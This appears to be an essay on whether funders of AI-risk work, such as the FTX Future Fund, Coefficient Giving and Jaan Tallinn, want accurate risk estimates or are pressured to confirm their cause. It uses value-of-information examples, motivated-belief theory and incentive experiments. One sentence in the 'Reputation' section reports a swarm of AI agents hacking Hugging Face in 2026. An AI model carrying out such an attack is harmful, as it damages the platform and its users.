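# Does a philanthropist's need for accurate estimates of AI risk offset the pressure to confirm its cause?

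## The argument, the funders and the pressures on them

Some philanthropists choose between causes by expected impact, giving where they estimate the next dollar would do the most good. Over the past decade or so, a few of them have given large sums to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence, above all the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. How much of their money should go there depends on the size of that risk. Nobody can measure it directly, so the funders rely on estimates, many of which they pay for themselves. Critics suspect that a funder with a stake in the cause will favour estimates that support it. The usual reply, the accuracy argument, is that a funder who allocates by expected impact wants true estimates, even disappointing ones, because errors misdirect its money.

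The FTX Future Fund made the argument most clearly in September 2022. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) offered up to $1.5 million for writing that changed their minds about AI. They wrote that their AI work might be "a misguided sideshow", that AI might deserve even more of their attention, or that they might be working on the wrong parts of the problem. They strongly suspected that at least one of these was true, and they wanted to know quickly because the answer would redirect "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". Nick Beckstead, who ran the Fund, published his estimates for people to challenge, including a 15% chance of existential catastrophe through loss of control if artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do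 any human job at low cost) arrives by 2070.

The announcement also includes the main objection. The staff conceded that entrants "could reasonably doubt" whether a funder would admit a mistake after it had "spent tens of millions of dollars funding this area". To address this doubt, they arranged for a second panel made up of outside judges, but FTX went bankrupt that November, before the contest closed. The need for accurate estimates and the pressure to confirm the cause both grow with the money involved. The more a funder has spent and plans to spend on AI, the more it stands to lose from a wrong estimate, and the more awkward it becomes to admit one.

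Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, had reasoned similarly some years earlier. Its co-founder Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, announced a programme of "worldview investigations" into the debatable beliefs behind its choice of causes, such as a nontrivial chance of transformative AI by 2036. He wanted to expose those beliefs to "maximal critical scrutiny", and said he would count it a major benefit if either the organisation or people who disagreed with it changed their minds, so persuasion was among the aims from the start. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls an early meeting of the team he later led. Its members wanted to explain their views on AI so that a thoughtful person who did not trust the staff could follow them, and then either agree or say where they had gone wrong. They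 expected few readers to do this, but thought that making it possible was good for their own thinking.

Unlike a philanthropist, a drug maker that sponsors research on its own product can profit from a favourable trial for as long as doctors and regulators believe it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 heavily cited trials funded by industry alone (92.1%), against 85 of the 106 where industry shared the funding (about 80%). A 2012 Cochrane review, cited in *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, found industry-funded studies 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome. Bias may not explain all of the gap, since companies tend to pay for trials that they expect to succeed. The Future Fund, by contrast, had no product to sell,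 and if it overestimated the risk from AI, it wasted money that could have done good elsewhere. But a firm that keeps losing money eventually shuts down, whereas philanthropy has poor feedback loops, as Coefficient Giving (2025) admitted when it announced its new name. A wrong estimate harms the people whom the money would otherwise have helped, and the funder may never hear of it.

### Who the funders are

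Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna, a former journalist, and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that it has no staff of its own. The couple work closely with Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded and whose staff investigate causes and recommend grants. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion the organisation has given away. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff expect to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI grants in 2026.

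Coefficient Giving funds more than a dozen causes, including AI, malaria, lead poisoning, farm animals and housing. The accuracy argument depends on this breadth, because money not spent on AI can go to another cause. Alexander Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that if a dollar does more good in one fund than in another, money should shift to the better fund until the returns are equal. Tuna came to philanthropy with the same idea. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) reported that advisers often told her to follow her passions, but she wanted a rigorous way to do the most good.

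Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and a founding engineer of Skype, gives on a smaller scale. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* puts his grants for that year at $51 million. He gives largely to organisations that work on existential and catastrophic risk, so he would have fewer ready alternatives than Moskovitz and Tuna if the estimate of AI risk were low. He relies on outside evaluators for part of his giving. Twelve of them assessed grants for him in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The nine who agreed to be named include Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Such evaluators are financially independent of the donor, but they are hardly neutral about AI risk.

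The accuracy argument applies best to the donor, less well to grantmaking staff and least well to grantees. Moskovitz and Tuna could leave the field without losing any salary. A programme officer for AI safety who showed that the risk is tiny would be making the case for closing the programme. A research group that depends on AI safety grants has even less to gain from a low estimate, and these groups also produce much of the evidence that the staff read. A sincere donor may therefore receive slanted advice even if nobody lies. A funder with many causes has some protection, because colleagues who work on other causes have reason to argue back. Berger previously worked in global health, and he says in his letter that he was at first sceptical that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought.

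These donors also have commercial interests in AI. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in the first funding round of the AI company Anthropic in 2021. Coefficient Giving also holds AI investments and has promised future equity from them to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's fortunes depend heavily on AI. More AI money is coming to philanthropy. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of the company's executives. It is hard to say which forecasts these interests would lead a donor to prefer. A donor with shares in an AI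 company might dislike a forecast that progress will stall, but also one so grim that governments would close the company down.

### Identity, sunk commitment and reputation

Confirmation pressure is anything that makes estimates supporting a funder's existing cause more welcome than estimates against it. For philanthropists, most of this pressure has little to do with personal gain, so the drug trials are a poor guide to its strength. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Grundy (2016) find substantial evidence that financial conflicts systematically bias research, but they object to treating every interest a researcher has as the same kind of conflict. The philanthropic version is called "white hat bias". *Is There an Academic Bias against Low-Energy Sweeteners?* quotes a definition of it as the distortion of information "in the service of what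 may be perceived as righteous ends". That article applies the term to nutrition research, but only as guesswork. The term describes a possible bias and does not establish how strong the pressure is in any given case.

The pressure to confirm the cause comes first from identity. SCAI's conference biography *Jaan TALLINN* (2023) introduces Tallinn as co-founder of both the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. If the risk from AI turned out to be negligible, he would have to revise his account of much of his working life, which would matter far more than losing any one grant. Identity acts mostly through motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they want, often without noticing, so they can sincerely believe they are following the evidence.

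A sunk commitment is money, staff, promises or public statements that a funder has already given to a cause and cannot recover by leaving it. In January 2019 Good Ventures awarded Georgetown University $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, under the heading of risks from advanced AI. Karnofsky described it as a five-year grant. A funder who allocates strictly by expected impact would ignore money already spent and consider only what the next dollar can do. Past spending can still give a funder a legitimate reason to stay, because a centre with trained staff may do more good per dollar than a new start in another field. From outside, it is difficult to tell that reasoning from reluctance to write off $55 million.

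Reputation is what other people think of the funder's judgement. In the summer of 2026, after a swarm of AI agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood a $36 million grant the previous November. Berger told Smith soon after the breach that the early bets on AI "have aged really well and look quite prescient". Tallinn has enjoyed such credit for longer. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, called him the technology investor who had arguably done the most about the threat. Both funders may deserve the praise, but they still have something to lose if a later estimate puts the danger low. A reputation for careful reasoning creates the opposite pressure, since a funder known for it loses standing when outsiders catch it ignoring good evidence.

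An unwelcome estimate is one that, if believed, would count against what the funder has already said or funded. Usually such an estimate is too low. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for people to found AI safety initiatives, opens with "The world is not ready for transformative AI", and a finding that the danger is slight would undercut that claim. But an estimate can also be unwelcome because it is high. At the end of 2018, Open Philanthropy was choosing to hold more money in reserve while it sought confidence about its causes. Strong evidence then that the risk was large and close would have counted against the delay and against budgets for other causes. The Future Fund allowed for both possibilities by offering its prizes for arguments in either direction.

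An estimate can be unwelcome to a person but welcome to his employer. Berger wrote in his letter that people who expected AGI soon had predicted events much more accurately than he had. He deserves credit for admitting this error in print, but correcting it also makes his organisation's early AI grants look better.

### Four questions to put to a funder

A funder can pay for unwelcome estimates, publish them, change its beliefs in response, and redirect its money. Each step is harder than the one before and is evidence of something different.

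When a funder pays for a commissioned critique (a review, forecast or essay meant to test the funder's own view), it shows that somebody inside wanted the test, or at least wanted to be seen wanting it. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* explains that Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 prize that year to show its continued interest in challenges to its views on AI. A funder with a budget in the hundreds of millions can afford many such prizes and ignore all the criticism they reward. Criticism can even serve the cause. When Daily Nous' *Change Their Minds, Win Money* reported the Future Fund's contest to philosophers, one commenter objected that critical essays about AI risk would still keep clever people talking about AI risk, at the expense of climate change or health care.

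Publishing a critique is riskier for the funder than keeping it private, because opponents can quote it. Publication also lets outsiders check the funder's reply against the critique. They still cannot tell whether the funder published reviews selectively, because they do not know about any it withheld.

Changes in funders' beliefs are the most direct evidence on the accuracy argument, but they are also the hardest to observe. They are easiest to track when a funder has stated a probability in advance, as Beckstead did with his 15%. Even then, it may be unclear whose belief counts. Beckstead noted that the figures were his own and did not necessarily represent the views of his team or the Fund's donors.

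Money is the hardest of the four to fake, but budgets change for many reasons besides beliefs. Donors grow richer or poorer, and good applicants may be scarce. In a March 2026 letter, Berger described taking rapid AI progress more seriously, but warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because grantmakers were short of time.

A funder that keeps its grants unchanged after reading a critique is not necessarily biased. The critique may be weak, or it may be good but not lower the funder's estimate enough to change the decision. Suppose a funder believes the risk is 15%, a critic argues for 1%, and the funder gives the critic's figure a quarter of the weight. Its new estimate is 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 1%, or 11.5%. If the funder would move its money elsewhere only once its estimate fell to 5%, it should carry on as before. A biased funder would accept thin evidence for a higher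 figure but demand much stronger evidence for a lower one.

The threshold also limits the accuracy argument. Berger told Smith that what first justified attention to AI was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". A funder who reasons like that may have a threshold far below 5%, perhaps below any estimate a critic is likely to defend. Continuing to fund the cause after a lower estimate would then be consistent with its principles. But the lower estimate would not save it any money, and saving money was supposed to be its reason for wanting an accurate one.

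## When an unwelcome estimate is worth having to a funder

How much an accurate estimate is worth to a funder depends on what the funder would do with it. Decision analysts measure this by the value of information, meaning how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out if they see a piece of evidence first. Suppose a funder must choose a division of its money, *a*, and a study could come back with any of several results, *s*. Then

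value of information = Σ P(*s*) × max E[good done | *a*, *s*] − max E[good done | *a*]

E stands for an average weighted by probability, and "max" means the funder picks the best division it can. The first term is the good the funder expects to do if it waits for the result and then chooses, and the second is the good it expects from choosing today. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Schlaifer (1959) for a version of this formula in money, and Howard (1967) for a version that gives the most one should pay for the evidence. For a funder who simply maximises expected good, the two versions agree.

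Under this definition, free evidence can never have negative value, because the funder can ignore it. Evidence has no value if no possible result would change where the money goes. Stanford University's *Value-of-Information* lists both rules.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mainly on global health, uses the calculation to decide which research to fund. GiveWell's Brown, Salisbury and Ball (2025) explain in *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* that a trial takes money away from programmes now but may direct much larger sums better later. The accompanying slides describe a trial that could influence $10 million a year for ten years. A positive result would let GiveWell spend that money at 11 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers instead of 10 times. Staff multiplied the gain by the 30% chance that the trial would change their view, then compared the result with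 the trial's cost. Another trial, of cash payments to parents who vaccinate their children, cost $4 million and led to more than $100 million in further grants. In 2025 GiveWell made 18 grants, worth about $39 million, specifically to inform later decisions.

The same arithmetic applies to any study that might change a funder's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, even though no trial can measure that chance.

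### A worked example

Suppose a funder has $1 billion to give. Each $1 million does one unit of good in a cause other than AI and *p* × *K* units in AI, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe and *K* covers everything else, such as how bad the catastrophe would be and how far money can reduce its likelihood. The funder believes that *p* is 15%. A free study has a 25% chance of returning an estimate of 3% and a 75% chance of returning 19%. The average, weighted by those chances, must equal the funder's current 15%, because a funder who expected the study to lower its estimate on average should lower the estimate today.

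The funder's decision threshold, the estimate at which it would move its money elsewhere, is 1/*K*. If *K* is 100, the threshold is 1%. AI work then does 15 units per $1 million at the current estimate, and 3 units if the study lowers the estimate to 3%. The funder would keep its money in AI work either way, so the study is worth nothing to it. The early case for AI that Berger described puts a funder in roughly this position.

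If *K* is 20, the threshold is 5%. Without the study, the funder puts everything into AI and expects 3,000 units. If the study returns 19%, the funder still puts everything into AI and expects 3,800. If the study returns 3%, AI work would yield only 600 units, so the funder moves its money to the other cause and gets 1,000. With the study, the funder expects an average of 0.25 × 1,000 + 0.75 × 3,800, or 3,100 units. The study therefore adds 100 units, as much good as $100 million does in the other cause.

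All of that value comes from the unwelcome result, because a figure of 19% would please the funder and leave its grants unchanged. A funder that follows the accuracy argument should therefore look hardest for research that might produce an estimate below its threshold, and it has little reason to pay for research that can only confirm its view.

The example assumes that the study is conclusive, whereas most critiques of AI risk only partly persuade a reader. A weaker review might conclude "low" 80% of the time if 3% were the right figure and 20% of the time if 19% were. A "low" verdict would then raise the chance that 3% is right from 25% to 57%, and the funder's estimate would fall from 15% to 9.9%. That is still above the threshold, so this review is also worth nothing. For the estimate to fall to 5%, the funder would have to be 87.5% sure that 3% is right. Few essays provide the evidence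 this requires, which would have to be 21 times as likely to appear if 3% is right as if 19% is.

Such a high bar need not be a sign of bias, because a funder that cares only about results should also be much more reluctant to leave AI than to stay. If the right figure is 3%, staying wastes 400 units, but if it is 19%, leaving gives up 2,800. This difference can justify keeping the funder's money in place, but not keeping its estimate at 15%.

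### The cost of switching and the cost of believing

Suppose now that changing course in public would embarrass the funder or lose it some of its grantees' trust. We can measure this harm by how much good the funder would give up to avoid it. With *K* at 20, switching after the 3% result would do 400 more units of good. If the harm is 200 units, the funder still switches, and the study is worth 50 units to it instead of 100. If the harm is more than 400 units, the funder reads the study, believes it and carries on as before. The study is then worth nothing to the funder, but the funder has no reason to refuse it.

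Discomfort at believing the bad news works differently, because the funder feels it as soon as it accepts the 3% figure, whatever it then does with the money. The study is now worth 0.25 × (400 − discomfort). If the discomfort is 200 units, the funder still wants the study. Above 400, it would refuse even a free study, so information can have negative value after all. The accuracy argument is weaker still when *K* = 100, because the study then offers no gain to offset the discomfort, and the slightest discomfort would make the funder refuse it.

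A funder that dreads switching causes may still commission critiques freely and publish them while leaving its grants alone, whereas one that dreads believing the unwelcome estimate will tend not to ask for critiques. Paying for criticism is therefore decent evidence that a funder does not greatly dread the belief, but very little evidence of whether it dreads switching.

### Dividing the money

So far the funder has given everything to the better cause. The economist Bryan Caplan retells Steven Landsburg's argument that a rational altruist should do this (Econlib 2008). A small gift leaves the most important cause still the most important, so the next dollar should go there too. The exception is a donor who is both extremely wealthy and extremely generous. A funder that expects to direct about $1 billion to AI in a year is such a donor, since it may use up the best opportunities in the field.

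Suppose, then, that the good done in each cause grows with the square root of the money spent there, so that four times the money does twice the good. The best AI share is now (*pK*)² / (1 + (*pK*)²). With *K* at 20, the shares are:

| Estimate of risk | AI share if all money goes to the better cause | AI share with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 100% | 94% |
| 15% | 100% | 90% |
| 10% | 100% | 80% |
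| 5% | no preference | 50% |
| 3% | 0% | 26% |

Every revision now moves some money, so accuracy regains value where it had none. On a scale where spending everything on the other cause does 1,000 units of good, the original study is worth about 27 units at *K* = 100, up from zero. The weaker review, which cut the estimate to 9.9% and changed nothing, would now shift about $105 million. (At *K* = 20 the original study is worth 76 units, somewhat less than before, because a funder that already splits its money has less to correct.)

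A funder still loses little by ignoring a small correction. If it lowers its estimate from 15% to 10%, it should move $100 million out of AI, but the move adds only about 22 units to a total of more than 2,200, because near the best split an extra grant does about as much good in either cause. A mild reluctance to move the money would outweigh that gain. But the funder can trim its AI share from 90% to 80% without announcing that it was wrong, so it should also be less reluctant to switch. Coefficient Giving's stated rule of shifting money until returns are equal fits this version of the example much better than the all-or-nothing one.

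### Donors who value perceived impact

Believing good evidence can make a donor less happy about a gift. *A theory of good intentions* (Niehaus 2020) starts from the fact that donors seldom experience the results of their gifts. Someone who sponsors a child abroad enjoys the thought that the child is eating well and attending school, and enjoys it just as much if the child has dropped out and the sponsor hasn't been told. Niehaus therefore assumes that donors value outcomes as they perceive them.

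In his model, a donor receives some information, decides what to give, and then may receive feedback on what the gift achieved. The donor's satisfaction depends on what he believes at the end. He cannot believe anything the evidence has ruled out, but he believes the most pleasant of the remaining possibilities, so if he gets no feedback he can assume the gift did well.

Such a donor tries to avoid all feedback after the gift, because it comes too late to improve his decision and may rule out the story he prefers. Before the gift, he wants some information. If he knows that an evaluation will come out next year, he would like to read it now, so that he doesn't back something that will disappoint him. But he wants early information only to the extent that it helps him predict feedback he can't avoid, because anything more would limit what he can believe without benefiting him.

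An earlier version of *A Theory of Good Intentions* (Niehaus 2017) works this out for a Manhattan marketing executive who gives to a charity helping an African farmer. If the true chance that all is well is *g*, and the chance of later feedback is *f*, the executive acts as though the chance that all is well were 1 − *f*(1 − *g*). For the AI funder, "all is well" means that 19% is the right figure, so *g* is 75%. If the funder is certain to learn the truth eventually, it uses 75% and its estimate stays at 15%. With only a 10% chance of learning the truth, it acts as though it were 97.5% sure of the higher figure, and its working estimate rises to 18.6%. With no chance of feedback, it acts on 19%.

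Many donors would not welcome a higher estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Niehaus separates several motives for giving. A pure altruist wants the people he helps to be well off, so he would be delighted to hear that the risk is 3%. An "impact philanthropist" wants to have made a difference, so he prefers to think that the need is great and his help effective. A donor who gives out of guilt prefers to think that the need is small and that giving more would have achieved little. Of the three, only the impact philanthropist has a reason to inflate the risk from AI. But he and the pure altruist would both like to think that their grants work, which in the example means a high *K*. Wishful thinking may therefore distort a funder's view of what its money achieves more than its view of the danger, although critics mostly argue about the danger.

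Charities have matching incentives. In *A theory of good intentions*, Niehaus finds that a charity raises the most from a pure altruist by publicising the need and suppressing information about its own effectiveness, and the most from an impact philanthropist by providing no information at all. An abstract for an Oxford seminar on the same work adds that competition between charities does not remove these incentives.

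Niehaus also explains why well-meaning people inside a cause might keep bad news to themselves. Accurate information helps donors move money to better causes, but it can also disappoint them, and they may then give less in total. An insider who stays silent may be protecting the people he serves, and may even be right to do so. But disappointment should do little to reduce the total given by a philanthropist who has already resolved to give a fortune away, since any money withheld from one cause is still available for others.

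The theory fits ordinary donors fairly well. Niehaus cites a survey in which only 3% of American donors said they had compared the effectiveness of alternatives, and the Hewlett Foundation's decision to end a $12 million effort to promote evidence-based giving because "most donors aren't even looking". The laboratory evidence is mixed, and Stehr (2022) found only a limited role for motivated beliefs about the impact of donations. A philanthropist who pays a large staff to compare causes before giving is unlike most of the donors in that survey. Under the theory, such a person must either care about outcomes even if he never learns of them, or expect to learn of them later. A funder of work on AI risk can expect little such feedback. If no catastrophe comes, he still will not know whether the chance was 3% or 19%, though shorter-range forecasts about AI can be checked sooner.

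### Past commitments and the price of error

Bénabou and Tirole (2016) argue in *Mindful Economics*, a survey of the wider research on motivated beliefs, that people trade a belief's accuracy against its appeal. They may avoid a source that could hold bad news, or read the bad news and fail to absorb it. The more they have already invested on the assumption that a belief is true, the more they are tempted to protect it. Holding the belief then leads them to invest more, which strengthens the temptation. Niehaus conjectures that giving follows a similar pattern, in which a donor who has backed a cause for any reason will want to think it worked, and so will back it again.

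Suppose, in the worked example, that accepting the 3% figure means a loss of one unit for the funder for every $2 million it has already spent on AI. With $1,000 million left to give, the funder would gain 400 units from switching, so it would welcome the study only if it had spent less than $800 million. With $10,000 million left, the gain would be 4,000 units and the threshold would rise to $8,000 million. Whether the funder welcomes the study therefore depends on the ratio of the money it has left to the money it has already committed. The Future Fund was well placed because it had spent tens of millions and apparently had hundreds of millions or more still to give, whereas a foundation that has committed most of its endowment to one cause is badly placed.

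Intelligence offers little protection against rationalising. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments in which the people who scored highest on tests of reflective thinking did better on neutral questions but were the most likely to rationalise on politically charged ones. They suggest that anger at more data is a sign that someone is protecting a belief, since a person who is merely mistaken has no reason to resent it.

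They also describe how denial can spread through an organisation, which they call "Mutually Assured Delusion". When one member's persistence in an error makes the consequences worse for everyone else, the others find the truth harder to face and join in the denial. In their account, this is likely where members share a common fate and have few ways out. Researchers whose whole field depends on the estimate have less of a way out than staff who could move to another programme in the same organisation.

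The argument that a funder needs accurate estimates assumes that the funder suffers from its own mistakes. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan proposes that people prefer some beliefs to others and indulge those preferences when being wrong does them little harm, which he calls rational irrationality. If a policy matters $10,000 to a voter, he still loses almost nothing by misjudging it and voting on the mistake, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. A large funder's decision does move the money, but the funder can still lose little from an error if strangers bear the harm. Caplan's example is a scientist who is immune to a virus and too sure of himself to worry about releasing it.

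The 400 units that the AI funder wastes by ignoring the 3% result would have gone to people helped by the other cause. If the funder gives each lost unit full weight, only a very strong attachment to its own cause could outweigh the loss. If it gives each unit a twentieth of that weight, the loss counts as only 20 units, and the prospect of an awkward conversation with old allies might be enough to outweigh it. Errors misdirect any funder's money, but this motivates only a funder who cares about the people who lose out.

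Caplan thinks people keep their rationality on "standby" and switch it on when being wrong would hurt them. Stalin let a quack's theories take over Soviet biology, which badly damaged agriculture, but he spared physics the same ideological treatment because he wanted an atomic bomb. On a smaller scale, people who feel sure of a claim often reconsider when someone offers them a bet. A philanthropist may likewise be careful about investments but lax about gifts. Caplan argues that checking up on charities increases a donor's effect on the world but reduces the boost to his self-image, and that a donor who avoids the subject "need not acknowledge" that his past gifts were badly allocated.

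The economist Alex Tabarrok said he found that passage unconvincing. Another economist, Bob Murphy, replied that the theory has people acting on beliefs they know deep down to be false, and that this could explain away any behaviour. Caplan's book partly answers him. It says people need only scrutinise a pleasant belief less until a mistake threatens to harm them, without ever finding the truth and discarding it. Murphy's objection is still reasonable when a critic uses the theory to explain why a particular funder disagrees with him, because the funder may simply have weighed the evidence differently.

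### Staff who report what the principal expects

Even a donor who wants the truth usually has to get it from other people. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed why employees may shade their reports towards the boss's opinion, even if the boss doesn't enjoy flattery. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains how this happens. A boss wants to know some quantity and has a rough estimate of it, which an employee can improve on by working harder. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can judge the employee's estimate only by how close it is to her own, so she rewards closeness. The employee then benefits from finding out what the boss thinks, although this effort tells the boss nothing about the quantity.

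The probability of an AI catastrophe fits these assumptions well. Suppose a donor privately estimates it at 15% and an analyst's research points to 3%. While the analyst does not know the donor's figure, his research is his best guide to what she will find reasonable, so his report still gives her information. Once he learns her figure, he gains most by reporting 15%.

In Prendergast's theory, a boss should therefore hide her opinion for as long as possible. AI funders have sometimes done the opposite, for good reasons. Beckstead published his 15% so that outsiders could attack it, and the Future Fund stated how far an entrant had to move its estimates to win the larger prizes. That openness helps critics who get paid for disagreeing, but it also tells employees and grant applicants what the funder expects to hear. Overcoming Bias objects to the theory, arguing that most real bosses of yes-men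 announce their views freely, perhaps because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

Economists disagree about how much better contracts can help. Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract can secure both hard work and truthful reports. A funder could write such a contract for an analyst, but most of the pressure on grantees comes from the hope of renewal, which no contract spells out. Nyman and Cummins (2013), in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, found that competition between employees can itself produce excessive agreement with preconceived notions, and grantees also compete for funding. Prat finds that observing an expert's actions, as distinct from their results,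 can lead the expert to conform. With AI risk, funders can see an analyst's recommendation at once but may never learn whether it was right.

Biased advisers can still be useful. In Calvert's model of political advice, a rational decision-maker may prefer sources that share her leanings, even if she takes no pleasure in agreement. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the idea to foreign policy: when an adviser argues against his known bias, the leader learns something that a neutral adviser could not have told her. Suppose an AI safety officer would report "low risk" half the time if the true risk were 3%, but only 5% of the time if it were 19%. Hearing "high risk" from him should raise the funder's estimate from 15% to just 16.6%, while hearing "low risk" should cut it to 6.7%. A donor who relies on evaluators with strong prior views on AI, as Tallinn does, is therefore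 not necessarily avoiding the truth. But the benefit depends on the adviser's willingness to give the surprising report, and an officer who expects it to end his programme has a strong reason to withhold it, unless the funder promises him another post, which would cost a large funder very little.

### When the argument should hold

The accuracy argument is strongest for a funder whose decision threshold lies within the range of estimates that informed people defend. The funder also needs another cause ready to absorb the money, and more left to give than it has already committed. The argument should work better for questions within a cause than for choosing the cause. An officer who learns that one line of AI safety research is hopeless can move its budget to another line and keep both his job and his beliefs about the danger. In the terms of the example, switching still brings a gain and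 both costs are small.

The argument should fail when the threshold is far below any estimate a critic would give, as with *K* = 100 and all-or-nothing giving, because nothing then offsets the pressure to confirm the cause. It should also fail for a donor who mainly wants to feel that he has made a difference and expects no feedback. And it should fail for a sincere donor whose analysts can tell her opinion in advance and have nothing to gain but her approval.

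Many funders will fall between these cases. They will pay for critiques, perhaps publish them, and then change their grants very little. A funder might do this because its threshold for switching is very low or because it finds switching too embarrassing. Outsiders can tell which only if the funder names its threshold before it sees the critique, because afterwards it can always pick a figure just below the critic's estimate.

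## Experiments on accuracy incentives, sunk commitments and donors' demand for information

The accuracy argument assumes that people reason more honestly when they lose something by being wrong. Experimenters test this by paying some participants for correct answers and comparing them with others who earn the same whatever they answer. Most participants are students or members of the public and the sums are usually small, so the results apply to a foundation with a billion dollars only by analogy. The experiments are more useful for showing which errors people stop making when they want to be accurate and which they still make.

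### Paying for correct answers

Supporters of an American president tend to report a healthier economy than his opponents do, even when the government publishes the correct figure. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) tested whether people believe what they tell pollsters on such questions. In national surveys, 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008 each answered five questions on matters such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. Some earned $1 or $2 for every correct answer. Among unpaid party supporters, 39.6% of answers were wrong in their own party's favor and 28.1% were wrong in the other direction, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Payment cut the bias to 6.1 points.

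Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found a larger effect in two experiments, one in a national survey and one with online workers. Small payments for correct answers narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for "don't know" answers, the gap shrank by about 80%.

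Much of the original gap therefore did not reflect sincere belief. Some people knew the correct answer was awkward for their party and gave a more favorable one instead. Others did not know the answer, and unless someone paid them to think or to admit ignorance, they guessed that things had gone well under their own party. The bias that remains after payment is a better measure of sincere error, though a larger payment might have reduced it further.

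The distinction matters for a funder because insincere statements do not misdirect its money. A foundation that exaggerates the danger from AI in public can still use its real estimate when it makes grants. Lazy guessing should also be rarer among staff who spend months on a question than among survey respondents who have less than two minutes. So payment mostly removed the kinds of bias that should be least common in a professional funder, and the bias that remained is the kind critics worry about.

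In the 2008 survey, Prior and colleagues told some unpaid respondents that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. This appeal reduced the bias from 9.9 points to 3.4, about as much as paying $2 an answer did. That is encouraging for an organisation whose staff earn no bonus for good forecasts but work among colleagues who expect accuracy. The results also qualify the finding, cited by Bénabou and Tirole, that reflective people rationalise more on politically charged questions. Respondents who knew more about politics were more biased when they had no incentive to be accurate, but not when they had one.

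Incentives appeared to work less well when questions touched on identity. The researchers added a reference to President Bush to each question for half the respondents in 2008, and the effect of the incentives fell by about half for that group, though the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a funder should find it easier to be accurate about a technical question, such as how fast computing costs are falling, than about whether AI safety deserves its place in the budget.

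### Accepting unwelcome evidence

A funder mostly has to judge other people's claims. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to this task in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*. Across four experiments, 3,364 Americans judged whether 16 political headlines were true. Half of the headlines were true, and half suited Democrats and half Republicans. Some participants could earn up to $1 for accuracy. Payment reduced partisan bias, the tendency to believe headlines more when they suited one's own side, by about 30%. Overall accuracy improved modestly. In the first experiment, paid participants judged an average of 11.0 headlines correctly, against 10.4 for the rest.

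Nearly all of the improvement came from true headlines that suited the other party. People in the first experiment accepted 38% of these without payment and 52% with it. Payment had no significant effect on belief in false headlines, including those that suited the reader's own side. If funders behave similarly, a wish for accuracy would make them more willing to accept a sound critique, but no quicker to notice a weak paper that supports their cause, so they would also need to commission critics of the favourable evidence.

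A second experiment, with 998 people, added a competing motive. Some participants were paid first to predict which headlines their own party's supporters would like, and then to judge whether the headlines were true. Each participant's score was the number of true headlines they accepted minus the number of false ones. Unpaid participants scored 2.0 and those paid only for accuracy scored 3.0, but those paid for both tasks scored 2.4, which was not reliably better than the unpaid group. A programme officer often has both tasks, because she has to work out whether a finding is right and can hardly avoid knowing how her grantees and colleagues will take it.

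Payment can also make people insincere. Participants in these experiments earned money for agreeing with professional fact-checkers, so a participant who disagreed with them could have guessed their view and reported that instead of his own. Rathje and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the effect. Few participants admitted to answering insincerely, and an unpaid appeal to accuracy gave them no reason to do so. That appeal still raised belief in true news from the other side by about 63% as much as money did.

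A good deal of bias remained in both the economic surveys and the headline experiments. Suppose confirmation pressure has raised a funder's estimate of the risk from 10% to 15%, and a desire for accuracy removes half of that distortion, about as much as payment removed in the surveys. The estimate falls to 12.5%. In the earlier example with square-root returns and *K* at 20, the funder would then give 86% of its money to AI instead of 90%, when the right share is 80%. With $1 billion to give, it would shift about $38 million away from AI, when it should shift $100 million.

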